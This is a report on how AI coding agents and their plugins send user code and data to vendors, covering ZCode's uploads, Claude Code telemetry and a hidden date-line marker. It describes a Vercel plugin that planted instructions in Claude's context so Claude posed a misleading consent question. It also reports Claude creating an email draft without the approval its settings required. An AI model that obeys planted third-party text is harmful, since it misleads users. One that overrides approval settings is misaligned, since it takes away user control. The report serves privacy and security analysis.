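The component that took the snapshots loaded whenever ZCode started with the user logged in. According to Feng's reading of the code, the client requested upload credentials with every prompt and collected the project only if the server granted them. Z.ai could in effect turn uploads on or off from its server, but ferstar found no setting like Grok's `disable_codebase_upload` that let users turn them off.

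ferstar's remedy was to go beneath the program. On macOS and Linux, a user can mark a folder as unchangeable, so that the operating system refuses every attempt to write there. With ZCode's snapshot folder locked in this way, ZCode can't build the archive and has nothing to send. The cost is that ZCode may lose its local rollback feature, which uses the same folder. Like a sandbox, the lock holds whatever the program's own settings say.

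### Z.ai's explanation and its gaps

Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day ferstar's article appeared, in a statement reported in 凤凰网's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026). Z.ai traced the problem to a "codebase indexing" feature, which was meant to build an index on the user's machine for recovering sessions, rolling back to earlier versions and producing a Repo Wiki, an automatically written guide to the project. Generating a wiki page could trigger an upload of repository data. Z.ai said it destroyed that data as soon as it had generated the page and kept none. It also said that the feature had been on by default in the period after launch and that it had now fixed the problem. It promised to publish the source code and bring in outside reviewers, and gave every user an extra reset of their weekly allowance.

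The apology came quickly and the features it names are ordinary, but its explanation accounts for little of ferstar's evidence. ferstar saw snapshots before every prompt, and a developer typing a prompt isn't generating a wiki page. Novaknown's *ZCode Could Send Your Git History to Z.AI* (2026) notes that ZCode's documentation described the wiki as something a user starts by clicking "Generate wiki", which makes an upload without that click even harder to explain.

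The Git data is also unexplained. ZCode's documentation now states that the wiki doesn't read the Git folder and sends only filtered code, as needed. If the wiki can work that way, it never needed the 86.6% that was Git data. DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) notes that Z.ai hadn't said exactly which files it uploaded, why they included Git history or what triggered a snapshot. "On by default" also implies that users could have turned the upload off, but neither of the two switches did that.

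Z.ai's assurance that it destroyed the data covers only retention, and only for snapshots sent during wiki generation. No outsider can check it. Z.ai hasn't said what became of snapshots that ZCode sent at other times, or who could open snapshots before they were deleted.

林 and 郑 also report that ZCode's public changelog for version 3.12.2, dated 16 September, two days before ferstar's article, listed an improvement to the memory use of "repository snapshot upload". Z.ai later deleted the line. The purpose of the uploads isn't clear from the entry, but it shows that Z.ai's engineers knew about them and were maintaining them, so they are unlikely to have been an unnoticed side effect of the wiki.

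ZCode's privacy policy did not warn users either. It covers text, files and code that a user submits "through conversation", which does not include an archive that the program builds in the background. In the terms of contextual integrity, the user had accepted the transmission principle that Z.ai receives what the user hands over during a task, but ZCode sent the same kind of material without the user handing it over.

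Nobody has shown a motive for the uploads. 林 and 郑 explain why people suspected that Z.ai wanted training data. A snapshot before the prompt, another after the task, and a record of whether the user rolled the change back make a labelled example of a programming problem and its solution, which companies otherwise pay people to produce. Grok's snapshots before and after each turn have the same structure. But a company collecting examples on purpose would want the prompts and the changes, and would have little use for hundreds of megabytes of cached images. 林 and 郑 think it more likely that engineers reused a general packing routine without considering what it would include, and the misplaced Git rule fits that explanation.

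### What each company changed

| | Grok Build 0.2.93 | ZCode |
|---|---|---|
| What users saw of it | Nothing in the conversation, though there were entries in a local log and a queue folder that could fill the disk | Nothing in the conversation, though there was an archive on the disk that users couldn't open |
| What the harness sent | Committed files with their full history, and an archive of each session | The working files, the Git folder and ZCode's global settings |
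| What the visible switches did | Governed training | One governed training, the other indexing on the server |
| Working setting on the user's machine | `disable_codebase_upload`, in a configuration file | None found |
| First change | Default retention off from 12 July, and uploads stopped by server-side flag on 13 July | Announced a fix on 18 September |
| Later change | A consent screen, and documentation of `/privacy` | Removal of the upload code |
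| Data already sent | Promised to delete it | Said it had destroyed the data once each wiki page was done |

In either case, the upload would have gone ahead even if the developer had refused every prompt, denied access to every file and turned off every visible privacy setting. The outward sign in both cases was a shortage of disk space, which led ferstar to notice ZCode's archive. cereblab found that Grok's queue of snapshots awaiting upload could grow to tens of gigabytes.

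xAI and Z.ai also both offered switches for the later stages, training and retention, to users whose complaint was about sending. xAI kept to that approach after the incident. Its new consent screen and `/privacy` let a user decide what xAI keeps, and the decision about what Grok uploads stayed in a configuration file and on xAI's servers.

On 24 September, Z.ai said it had removed the upload routes from ZCode altogether, according to TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026). Three days earlier, Novaknown had found no independent test of the first fix. Removing code is a stronger measure than setting a flag, because the vendor can't restore the feature without shipping a new version, which outsiders can inspect. The removal does nothing for users who haven't updated. Their copies still request upload credentials with each prompt, so they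 depend on Z.ai's server continuing to reject those requests.

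## Switches for training, retention and telemetry

Most coding agents offer switches like the ones that failed to stop the uploads in Grok Build and ZCode. Even when these switches work as described, most take effect only after the code has left the machine. A training opt-out limits how the company uses the code, and a retention setting limits how long the company keeps its copy. A telemetry setting does stop the agent from sending some data, but only measurements and reports, so the agent still sends model requests.

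### The late-fee repair with everything off

Suppose the developer in the billing example has a consumer Claude account, has turned off telemetry and has opted out of training, which also brings the shortest retention period on that plan. Anthropic still receives `billing.py`, its tests and, if the agent opens `.env`, the database password, just as it would under the default settings.

Opting out still limits how much a breach could expose, which is a good reason to do it. It cuts the time Anthropic keeps the data from five years to 30 days. For someone who uses the agent at a steady rate, the amount stored eventually levels off at the daily amount multiplied by the retention period, so the shorter period makes it about sixty times smaller. An intruder would find a month of the developer's sessions instead of five years of them.

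Turning off telemetry changes less for this developer because it only removes the record of how long the tool calls took and whether they succeeded.

### Claude Code's other flows

Soldani's handbook, which follows Anthropic's documentation as of 12 November 2026, lists five data flows besides model requests. Users control four of them with environment variables and the fifth with a line in a settings file.

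| Flow | What Anthropic receives | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Latency, reliability and usage patterns | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` |
| Error reports | Messages and stack traces, after redaction | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING` |
| `/feedback` and similar commands | A copy of the conversation, including code | `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND` |
| Satisfaction survey | The rating, and the transcript if the user separately agrees | `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY` |
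| Web address check | The hostname of a site the agent wants to fetch | `skipWebFetchPreflight` |

A combined switch, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, turns off the first four. It does not turn off the web address check, in which Anthropic compares the hostname with a blocklist before the agent opens the page, or the automatic installation of Anthropic's official marketplace, a catalogue of add-ons. Each of these has its own opt-out.

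The first exception, which checks web addresses against a blocklist, protects the user. For most people it reveals little, because Anthropic can already see in the model request which page the agent is trying to fetch. It matters more for companies that run Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, often to keep their data with Amazon. Claude Code turns off metrics, error reports and feedback uploads by default for these customers, but it still sends the address check to Anthropic. Without the check, the agent will try any address, so Soldani advises customers who turn it off to set permission rules for particular sites.

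Claude Code now sends error reports only for users with individual subscriptions who connect directly to Anthropic, and only in version 2.1.198 or later.

According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to any value turns telemetry off, so a user who sets it to `0`, perhaps hoping to turn telemetry back on, has still opted out. `DO_NOT_TRACK`, which many developer tools recognise, follows the usual convention, so setting it to `0` leaves telemetry on.

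Setting either variable also stops Claude Code from fetching its server-side flags. The program then uses its built-in values and loses anything that depends on a fetched flag. On the Pro, Max and Team plans, that includes auto mode as the starting mode, so a developer who only wanted to stop the measurements may find that new sessions start in Manual mode, with its approval prompts. After Grok Build, some users may want to stop the vendor from changing the program remotely while still sending it measurements. Anthropic provides a separate variable for that, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`.

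Employers can also collect their own telemetry. Claude Code can export logs through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, to a server the employer chooses. By default these logs leave out prompts and file contents, but the employer can add them, up to the full body of every model request. Anthropic doesn't receive this data. A developer who has used every opt-out Anthropic offers may still be sending entire conversations to their employer's monitoring team.

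The promise that metrics exclude code and prompts also depends on what counts as a usage pattern. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of its own code. Part of it appears to scan prompts for signs of frustration, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. If the result goes into the metrics, they still contain no prompts and the promise holds, but Anthropic has learned something about what the user typed.

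### How long Anthropic keeps a session

The retention period depends on the account, on the training choice and on how the session reached Anthropic. These are Soldani's figures for November.

| Session | Retention |
|---|---|
| Consumer plan, training allowed | 5 years |
| Consumer plan, training refused | 30 days |
| Team, Enterprise or API, standard terms | 30 days |
| Enterprise with zero data retention | Not stored after the response, except where the law or misuse requires it |
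| Transcript sent with `/feedback` | 5 years |
| Transcript sent after the survey | Up to 6 months |
| Session flagged for a policy violation | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic doesn't train its generative models on commercial customers' code or prompts unless the customers opt in.

The last row overrides the ones above it, including zero data retention. Anthropic flags sessions to catch abuse, and keeping flagged sessions is the only kind of retention that no user can decline. A developer who asks the agent to attack the billing program's login page as a security test could plausibly trigger a flag and have the session kept for two years.

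Zero data retention is the strongest retention control on offer, but few people can get it. Anthropic reviews each organisation before granting it, and administrators can't turn it on from the settings page. In Claude Code, it covers model requests made through Claude for Enterprise and, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, API keys owned by a commercial organisation. It doesn't cover chats on Anthropic's website or anything a connected tool receives. Anthropic still collects account emails and usage statistics for its analytics page.

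Zero data retention also removes features. Anthropic disables cloud sessions and Remote Control, which lets a user follow a session from another device, because both need a stored transcript. `/feedback` stops working too. Anthropic's Fable models, its most capable, require retention by default, and whether a customer with zero data retention can use them depends on Anthropic's policies.

The promise depends on which login a developer uses. It doesn't cover sessions where a developer at a covered company signs in with a personal account or uses another organisation's API key, even on a company laptop or with company code. Administrators can require developers to log in to the right organisation, but Soldani notes that this check doesn't apply to every kind of credential.

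### Seven agents on the wire in 2025

Between July and September 2025, the network security firm Chaser Systems measured what seven agents did, rather than relying on the intentions companies state in their terms. Each agent ran in a sandbox whose only route to the internet was a proxy that decrypted the traffic. Each had to add a leaderboard to a small Flappy Bird game, commit the change and run the tests. Where an agent had a telemetry setting, Chaser ran the job with telemetry off, with it on, and with it on but its telemetry addresses blocked.

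| Agent | With telemetry off | With telemetry on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None reported | Almost 1,000 requests, 2.4 MB |
| Gemini CLI | None reported | 8 batched requests |
| Junie (JetBrains) | None reported | 6 batched requests in 30 minutes |
| Zed | None if turned off beforehand | About 5 batched requests |
| GitHub Copilot | Requests to three telemetry addresses | About 260 requests to four addresses |
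| Cursor | No setting found | Same in Privacy Mode as in Share Data mode |
| Codex | No setting found | No separate telemetry seen |

The telemetry setting failed outright only in Copilot. With telemetry set to "off" in Visual Studio Code, the editor still sent six requests to two Copilot telemetry addresses. These requests had no content, but their headers included a client identifier and version numbers, so the telemetry servers could still identify the user. The editor also sent requests with little more than basic system information to a third address, and the setting did not seem to affect them. Nothing in the capture suggests that any of these requests contained code, so the harm was small.

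Zed sent one request before a user could finish turning off telemetry on its welcome screen. Chaser avoided this request only by writing the settings file before starting Zed.

Cursor was the hardest to judge because it encoded its traffic and sent nearly everything to the same few addresses. Privacy Mode made no visible difference to telemetry or file uploads. In both modes, Cursor's servers received whole project files for context and background processing. Cursor's promise concerned training and storage, so this doesn't show that Cursor broke it. But a developer who thought Privacy Mode kept files on their own machine would have been wrong.

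Every agent on which Chaser blocked the telemetry addresses kept working. Gemini CLI tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry as before, apparently because it retried each failed request. Codex had no separate telemetry address to block, since it contacted only the address that handled model requests. Apart from those requests, it sent little beyond a session identifier and a version number.

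These measurements cover one laptop and versions that are now more than a year old. Claude Code was at 1.0.85, and Cursor has since replaced its index. They are still evidence that settings with similar names can do quite different things. Traffic measurements can't show the effect of a training setting, however, because that choice takes effect on the company's servers after the code has arrived. Codex had a training option in OpenAI's web console, off by default, and turning it on made no difference to the traffic.

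### Who has to act to stop training

Outsiders can't observe whether a vendor trains on user data, but they can check the default setting. In the summer of 2025, Codex users on OpenAI's console had to opt in to training. Cursor put new accounts in Share Data mode and gave them 24 hours to change it before training on their data began. Anthropic switched its consumer accounts from opt-in to opt-out while Chaser was still testing, and gave users until 28 September to decide.

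Since April 2026, GitHub has trained models on what people on Copilot's individual plans type and receive, including code snippets and the surrounding context, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. As with Anthropic, the default changed for people who accept standard terms but not for customers who negotiate contracts. Individual plans also lack Copilot's content exclusion, so the training switch is one of the few controls those users have.

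### Scoring the promises

AL-Maamari (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?*, tried to rank vendors by their published commitments. The scorecard has 14 criteria in three categories, and each vendor gets 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. A legal expert and a data protection officer divided 100 points among the categories to set the weights:

Score = 100 × (0.325 *A* + 0.425 *B* + 0.25 *C*),

where each letter is the share of available points the vendor earned in that category. *A*, data governance, includes consent for training, ownership of code and where the data is stored. *B*, technical safeguards, covers encryption, access control, outside audits, anonymising training data and filtering secrets out of prompts. *C*, transparency and control, covers opt-outs, telemetry, retention periods and whether the vendor publishes a document describing its model.

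Google Gemini scored highest at 89.25, followed by Anthropic's Claude (81.88), GitHub Copilot (78.75), Amazon Q Developer (72.38) and OpenAI's GPT models (68). Keeping secrets out of prompts is the safeguard that would matter most when the billing agent opens `.env`, and four of the five left it to users.

One policy change could alter the ranking. Claude earned credit as the only assistant that asked consumers to opt in to training, but Anthropic dropped that policy within months of the mid-2025 snapshot. The published totals fit equal weights within each category, which makes each of the two points for training consent worth 3.25 on the final scale. Losing one of them would take Claude to 78.63, just below Copilot.

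The scorecard also measures only documents, and AL-Maamari did not test the products. OpenAI scored lowest, yet its Codex sent the least data of the first three agents Chaser tested and no separate telemetry. The command-line agent from Gemini, which scored highest, had telemetry on by default for free users and flooded the network when Chaser blocked it. Both results can be right, since a company can write clear terms for a program that sends a lot of data. But a buyer who picks a tool by its score is relying on vendors' promises, and AL-Maamari's own evidence shows that these can fail for reasons outside the vendor's control. For example, a court ordered OpenAI to keep some user data after the company had told users they could delete it.

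### A marker in the date line

In mid-2026, two developers independently found that Claude Code was sending Anthropic information that no telemetry setting could block. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits the first report to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777. On 30 June, Thereallo (2026) published the relevant code from version 2.1.196 in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*.

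Claude Code's model requests include the line "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The hidden code changed the punctuation of that line to record whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, whether the address that received the requests was on a list of domains, and whether that address contained the name of a Chinese AI lab, such as `deepseek` or `zhipu`. If the time zone matched, the code replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes. It chose one of four apostrophes that look almost the same on screen to record the other two results. A developer in Shanghai whose requests went through a listed reseller would have sent "Today’s date is 2026/06/30", with a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one.

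The check ran only for people who had pointed Claude Code at an address other than Anthropic's. Schmalbach's *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers* lists corporate gateways and local proxies among the ordinary reasons for doing so, along with unofficial resellers. Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* counts roughly 147 domains on the list. The program stored both lists in scrambled form so that a simple text search wouldn't find them.

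The marker carried a guess about the user's country, drawn from the clock, and a guess about their affiliation, drawn from a web address. It contained no coordinates or name, so the Chinese outlet 全天候科技 overstated what it could hold when it later wrote that Claude Code had sent back users' location and identity. The same block of context does include the user's email address, in plain text, whenever Claude Code has one. Anthropic already knows the email of anyone who logs in, but a reseller or gateway operator between the user and Anthropic may not.

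No privacy setting would have stopped the marker. The code that Thereallo published returns early if requests go straight to Anthropic, and otherwise checks only the address and the time zone, not the user's telemetry or training choice. A user could have avoided the marker by changing the time zone or the gateway's name, or by patching the program, but only if they knew about it. According to The Decoder, the release notes for the version that introduced the marker didn't mention it.

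Nobody seems to have published a captured request with an altered date line, and Thereallo's machine would have produced the normal one because it connected directly to Anthropic. The evidence is still strong, because Anthropic confirmed the behaviour. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, called it "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent account abuse by unauthorised resellers and to protect against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers. He said stronger protections had since replaced it and the next release would remove it. The Reddit post dates the code to version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, so either the experiment began in an earlier version or his "March" was approximate.

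Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted on 7 July that Anthropic had removed the marker but published no detailed account of it. Belanger (2026) got no immediate reply to a request for comment, and reports in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* that Alibaba had by then banned its staff from using Claude Code at work.

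Thereallo accepts the purpose but objects to the method, arguing that Anthropic could have sent an openly documented telemetry field. Anthropic had a reason not to, because a reseller could have switched off such a field or removed it in transit, whereas the date line travels inside the prompt. But the disguise was nearly as easy to defeat once somebody had found it, and it damaged the credibility of the company's other privacy claims. People who had set `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` had good reason to think they had opted out of this kind of measurement.

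### Refusals on the web

Cookie banners are the best-studied privacy switches, because a researcher can press "reject" and watch what the website does next. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 1,426 European websites whose banners used the advertising industry's standard for recording consent. On 141 of them, the banner recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything, and on 27 it recorded consent after the visitor had refused. In more detailed tests of 560 sites, 54% had at least one suspected legal violation.

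Later audits automated the clicking and examined the cookies themselves. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues used a program to read the cookie notices on 97,000 websites popular in the EU, work through their settings, and compare the declared purposes with the cookies that appeared. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected data even after a visitor refused. This figure is uncertain because the program has to infer each cookie's purpose.

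The two rates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. A banner can record a refusal correctly while the site keeps setting cookies.

The comparison with coding agents has limits. Many websites are small and install banner software they barely understand, whereas a few large companies run the main coding agents and have business customers who can sue. Still, websites often fail to honor refusals, even though anyone with a browser can check. A training opt-out takes effect on a server that outsiders can't see, so a similar failure could go unnoticed for years.

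### Reasons to collect, and who should have to choose

Vendors have reasonable uses for this data. Error reports help them find faults that appear only on some users' machines, and Anthropic says it uses the small amount of telemetry its desktop app sends by default to diagnose issues and improve the product. Monitoring also helps vendors catch abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company used request metadata, among other clues, to trace a large distillation campaign to the Chinese lab MiniMax while it was still under way. Sessions are valuable as training examples too, which is why ZCode's snapshots aroused suspicion.

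AL-Maamari argues that opt-in consent should be the standard on every tier, and calls training by default a dark pattern that exploits users' inertia. The argument is strongest for training. Anthropic doesn't need to train on the late-fee function to repair it, so the use fails Apthorpe's test of necessity. Training is also hard to reverse, because deleting a session doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. And the harm often falls on someone other than the person who failed to opt out, as when a freelancer's session contains a client's code.

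If training were opt-in, few people may agree to it, and models may improve more slowly for everyone. If so, most users who now contribute data do so because of the default and never decided to. However, Anthropic's consumer models improved under an opt-in rule until 2025, and its commercial customers still have one.

Abuse monitoring can't depend on user consent, because the people it is meant to catch would decline. It is better to ask vendors to disclose what they collect and how long they keep it, as happened with the two-year limit on flagged sessions but not with the altered apostrophe.

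Error reports and usage metrics fall in between. They contain less information than a session does, and vendors lose useful information if only enthusiasts send them. JetBrains handles them fairly. When Chaser's tester first opened JetBrains's editor, it asked whether to send telemetry, with neither answer selected, and wouldn't continue until the tester chose one.

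## Plugins and connected tools as further recipients

Claude Code's opt-outs limit only what Anthropic collects. Installing a plugin, a package of extensions that often comes from another company, can add a recipient that those settings don't cover. In April 2026, the developer Akshay Chugh found that a plugin from Vercel, a web hosting company, was sending Vercel the full text of the shell commands Claude Code ran, even in projects unrelated to Vercel.

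### How outside software attaches to an agent

A Claude Code plugin can include skills (written guidance that the model loads when relevant), MCP servers (which offer the model extra tools) and hooks. A hook is a command or web address that the harness calls when a particular event occurs. According to Anthropic, these events include the start and end of a session, each prompt the user submits, and the moments before and after almost every tool call. The harness sends the hook a description of the event, which includes the prompt for a hook on prompts and the command the agent is about to run for a hook on tool calls.

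Hooks are harder for a user to control than MCP servers. The model has to make a tool call to pass anything from the conversation to an MCP server, so the user can refuse the call or write a deny rule for it. The harness runs a hook without a permission prompt, and the hook may not appear in the model's context.

A plugin can also read data that the harness doesn't send it. Anthropic warns that plugins can run any code with the user's privileges, and *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026) lists the terminal, local files and environment variables among what they can reach. In the billing example, a `Read` deny rule would stop Claude, but not a plugin's own program, from opening `.env`.

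### Terms that stop at the vendor

Connecting a remote MCP server to an online account usually involves OAuth, with its familiar screen for approving one service's access to your account on another. That screen covers only what the agent may take from the service. For example, skills.sh's *vercel-api* describes a connection that gives the agent read access to a Vercel account, but Vercel also receives what the model writes in its queries, which the screen doesn't cover. Claude may also request broader permissions than necessary. Anthropic says that if a service doesn't list the permissions it needs, Claude requests those published by the service's login system.

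Once the data arrives, the recipient's terms apply. Anthropic tells users that each connector has its own privacy policy and advises them to read it first. Opting out of training at Anthropic therefore doesn't stop other companies from training on a user's data. Under its March 2026 terms, Vercel (2026) lets customers on its two cheaper plans opt out of AI training on their data, but not out of other uses of that data to improve its products. Neither applies to Enterprise customers. A freelancer who wants no company to train on a client's code may have to find several companies' opt-out pages.

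A company that builds an agent into its own product can become a recipient in the same way. In *Allow AI Assistant Telemetry To Be Disabled*, a user of the game engine Unity posted a captured payload from June 2026. The payload, which was being sent to a Unity analytics address, contained the user's prompt and the assistant's reply. The user asked for a way to turn this off without modifying Unity's code.

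### The Vercel plugin in April 2026

Vercel launched its plugin to give coding agents up-to-date knowledge of its products. The plugin observed file edits and terminal commands as they happened and added relevant guidance to the model's context. That explains why it examined commands on the user's machine, but it could have done so without sending them anywhere.

TechRadar's *'That felt wrong'*, which reports Chugh's findings, describes several layers of telemetry. The table combines that description with a copy of the plugin's documentation from 10 April.

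| Data | Default | What turned it off |
|---|---|---|
| Device identifier, operating system, detected frameworks and software versions, at the start of each session | Sent | `VERCEL_PLUGIN_TELEMETRY=off` |
| Full text of shell commands | Sent | `VERCEL_PLUGIN_TELEMETRY=off` |
| Tool names and the skills the plugin had loaded | Sent | `VERCEL_PLUGIN_TELEMETRY=off` |
| Text of the user's prompts | Not sent unless the user agreed | Refusing, not answering, or the same variable |

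Vercel's documentation mentions session metadata, tool names and skills but not the text of commands. On the forum Hacker News, a Vercel engineer posting as andrewqu confirmed that the plugin collected commands, and another user reported finding all of their commands logged word for word.

The engineer called the data anonymous because the identifier was a random number with no link to personal information or a Vercel account. This defence is weak because the number linked every command from one machine. Commands often contain names, for example in the path to a user's home folder, so a single command can identify the person behind all the others. According to ww-w.ai's *Delete the Vercel Claude Code Plugin. Here's Why I Did*, the plugin created the identifier at installation and never changed it. Dify, a platform for building AI applications, counts device identifiers as personal data in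 its rules for plugin authors.

The billing program has nothing to do with Vercel. But suppose the agent opens `.env` to see why the tests fail, then checks the database with a command that includes the password. Anthropic would already have the password, and now Vercel would have it too. One Hacker News user had seen Claude Code put a secret into a command, and planned to tell colleagues that every secret on a machine with the plugin was compromised. The old server password would have been safer, because the command `git log -p billing.py` doesn't contain it and Chugh's complaint concerned the text of commands, not their output.

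Another commenter thought the concern was misplaced, since anyone who lets an agent handle secrets has already lost control of them. But a developer can accept Anthropic receiving the data, because the model needs it, and still object to sharing it with a hosting company that has no part in the task.

TechRadar notes that the plugin scanned configuration files to identify projects that used Vercel's products, but didn't use the result to limit telemetry. The engineer said the plugin ran everywhere on purpose, to help people who were starting something new, such as a chat app. That justifies offering advice in an empty folder, but not logging commands in an established Python project.

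### A consent question in Claude's voice

Chugh noticed the plugin because Claude asked, during unrelated work, whether to share prompt text. The plugin had added instructions to Claude's context telling it to ask the question and then run a shell command that depended on the answer. The command wrote "enabled" or "disabled" to a file in Claude Code's settings folder. The question looked like any other from Claude, and TechRadar reports that nothing on screen showed that it came from a plugin.

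Users therefore could not tell who was asking, and the question was misleading about what refusing would do. It described the existing collection as "anonymous usage data such as skill injection patterns and tools used", which hardly suggests that it included the full text of commands. Refusing stopped only the collection of prompt text. According to the post by ww-w.ai, most people who clicked "No thanks" would think they had opted out of everything.

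The record of consent was also unreliable. Claude interpreted the user's answer and wrote the file, so if it misread a vague reply, the file would show a choice the user never made. The engineer himself called the method a "prompt injection approach" because it used text from a third party to make the model act.

His defence was that Claude Code's plugin system offered no better way to ask. Chugh partly accepted this and blamed Anthropic for the limitation, but thought Vercel was wrong to ship the question anyway. The limitation has since eased. According to Anthropic's November documentation, a plugin can declare options that Claude Code itself asks about when the user enables the plugin, and most of these also appear in Claude Code's settings panel. Anthropic doesn't date the basic feature, so it may not have existed in April. Anthropic also says that an MCP server can open its own form.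 The limitation affected only how Vercel could ask, so Vercel could still have left command logging off.

### Vercel's reply and changes

On Hacker News, the engineer promised clearer wording and said the data was used only to improve the plugin, for example by showing which skills loaded too often. He argued that Vercel could not improve it without measurements. Chugh replied that nobody was asking Vercel to give up measurements entirely. He wanted basic telemetry to be opt-in, described in plain language, and collected only in Vercel projects.

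By 29 July, Vercel had met most of this. Its documentation states that the plugin collects no prompt text, shell commands or tool calls. Telemetry is still on unless the user turns it off, but it now sends only one event a day to record that the plugin is in use, and another with the name of each Vercel skill the agent loads. The plugin's automatic features start only in empty folders and in projects that use Vercel's products, although the page doesn't specify whether the daily event follows the same limit.

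The page doesn't mention the commands Vercel had already received. Vercel's product page still describes a plugin that "watches your files and tool calls", but the documentation lists only hooks that run at the start of a session.

The plugin now supports eleven tools, including Codex, Cursor and Grok Build. If someone leaves one agent over its privacy terms and installs the same plugin in another, Vercel remains a recipient of their data.

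### What a user sees before installing

Claude Code now shows more before installation than it did in April. As of November, the details screen can list the commands, skills, hooks and MCP servers that a plugin will add. Anthropic introduced the list in version 2.1.145. Scripps AI Enablement dates a feature from two versions earlier to May, which places the list after the Vercel episode. Anthropic says that for some plugins from other marketplaces, the screen shows only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation.

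A careful reader of the list would have learned that Vercel's plugin had hooks, but not that the hooks sent anything to Vercel. The screen estimates how much text the plugin adds to each model request, which affects the user's costs, but gives no similar estimate of what leaves the machine. A plugin author can supply a link to a privacy policy, which Anthropic uses for the plugin's entry in its directory, but Claude Code ignores the link when it loads the plugin.

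Marketplaces vary in how they check plugins. Anthropic chooses what goes into its official marketplace, and its community marketplace takes plugins that have passed automated validation and safety screening. Kapner's claim that there is no central vetting is therefore too strong for these two, though it holds for a marketplace that anyone can publish. Screening doesn't guarantee how a plugin handles data. Anthropic says it doesn't control what software plugins include, and it reviews connectors against listing criteria but doesn't audit the security of any MCP server. Its published terms require developers who list software in the directory to have an accurate privacy policy if they collect personal data. However, a developer may find it convenient to decide that a log of shell commands with a "random" identifier isn't personal data.

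Descriptions can also be out of date or wrong. Anthropic's *Vercel* listing, which had 227,688 installs in June, advertised the commands `/vercel-logs` and `/vercel-setup`. Neither was among the five commands in the plugin's April documentation, so the listing may have described an earlier version.

A plugin may change after the user reviews it. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from the official marketplace and shows a short notice afterwards. An update can fix a problem the user never heard about, but it can also add a hook the user hasn't reviewed. A plugin may also depend on other plugins, which Claude Code installs with it and lists in the success message after installation.

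When installing a plugin, users can enable it in every project on the machine or only in the current repository. If the developer had enabled Vercel's plugin only in the repository where they wanted it, Vercel would not have received the billing project's commands. The shell command for installing plugins enables them in every project by default.

### Separate consent for each recipient

To consent to Vercel separately, a user in April would have needed to see a notice like this: "Vercel wants to receive every command Claude runs, in all your projects, along with a number that identifies this computer. Vercel will keep this for [period] and use it to improve the plugin. The plugin works without it." The last sentence is the engineer's own claim about the off switch, and it means the collection fails Apthorpe's test of necessity.

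The harness would have to ask for permission in a way that neither the model nor the plugin can imitate, and a refusal would have to cover everything the plugin sends. Showing users an example of the data would help more than naming its category, because people who would agree to share "tools used" might hesitate if they saw their last ten commands. Vercel already offers something similar for its own command-line program, and a 2025 copy of its *Telemetry* explains how users can have the program print its telemetry instead of sending it. If an update changed the recipient or the type of data, the harness would need to ask again.

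One question per recipient wouldn't add much to approval fatigue, because most people install only a handful of plugins.

The harder problem is that the harness can't verify that a plugin respects the user's choice. It could withhold prompts and commands from the hooks of any plugin the user had refused, which would probably have been enough for Vercel's plugin, because it relied on data that Claude Code passed to it. But a dishonest plugin could get the same information from the session transcripts that Claude Code stores on disk in plain text. As long as plugins run with the user's full privileges, the harness could enforce a refusal only for the data it passes to them itself. For everything else, the user would have to rely on the plugin author's promise.

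## Permission systems that follow the data

A deny rule protects a file and an approval prompt covers an action, but neither applies to the file's contents once they have been copied elsewhere. In the billing example, the database password can pass from `.env` into a test's output, then into a model request, and then into a comment on the issue tracker. Researchers have proposed permission systems that attach rules to the information itself, so a rule about the password still applies after the agent has copied it.

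### Three aims and an overlooked adversary

Michael and Roesner chose their 21 proposals because each lets individual users have their own permissions, whereas many products apply one policy to everybody. Three aims recur in the proposals. The first is to save users effort, for example by accepting rules in ordinary language or predicting them. The second is to write rules in a formal notation with an exact meaning. The third is to enforce rules deterministically, with ordinary code or the user deciding whether an action breaks a rule, so the outcome doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

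Twelve of the proposals reduce the user's effort, eleven use formal rules and twelve enforce deterministically, but none does all three. The aims conflict because somebody has to turn an everyday sentence into an exact rule, and if the user doesn't, a model usually does. Michael and Roesner think a system could meet all three aims, because several already meet two.

The commercial agents are worse at enforcing permissions. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking. According to the browser's log, Claude had marked the call as needing no approval, and Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. The researchers reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. Users could turn the behaviour off only by blocking the tool.

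Commercial agents are better at letting users change their minds about permissions, which only six of the 21 proposals clearly allow. But Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, had no way to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session, so the permission still applied when a user reopened an old session.

The most important finding for vendor collection is which adversaries the proposals try to guard against. Some guard against more than one, so the counts add up to more than 21.

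| Assumed adversary | Proposals |
|---|---|
| A well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or falls for planted instructions | 10 |
| Makers of third-party tools | 6 |
| Outside data only, such as a hostile web page | 2 |
| The company that provides the agent | 1 |
| None stated | 6 |

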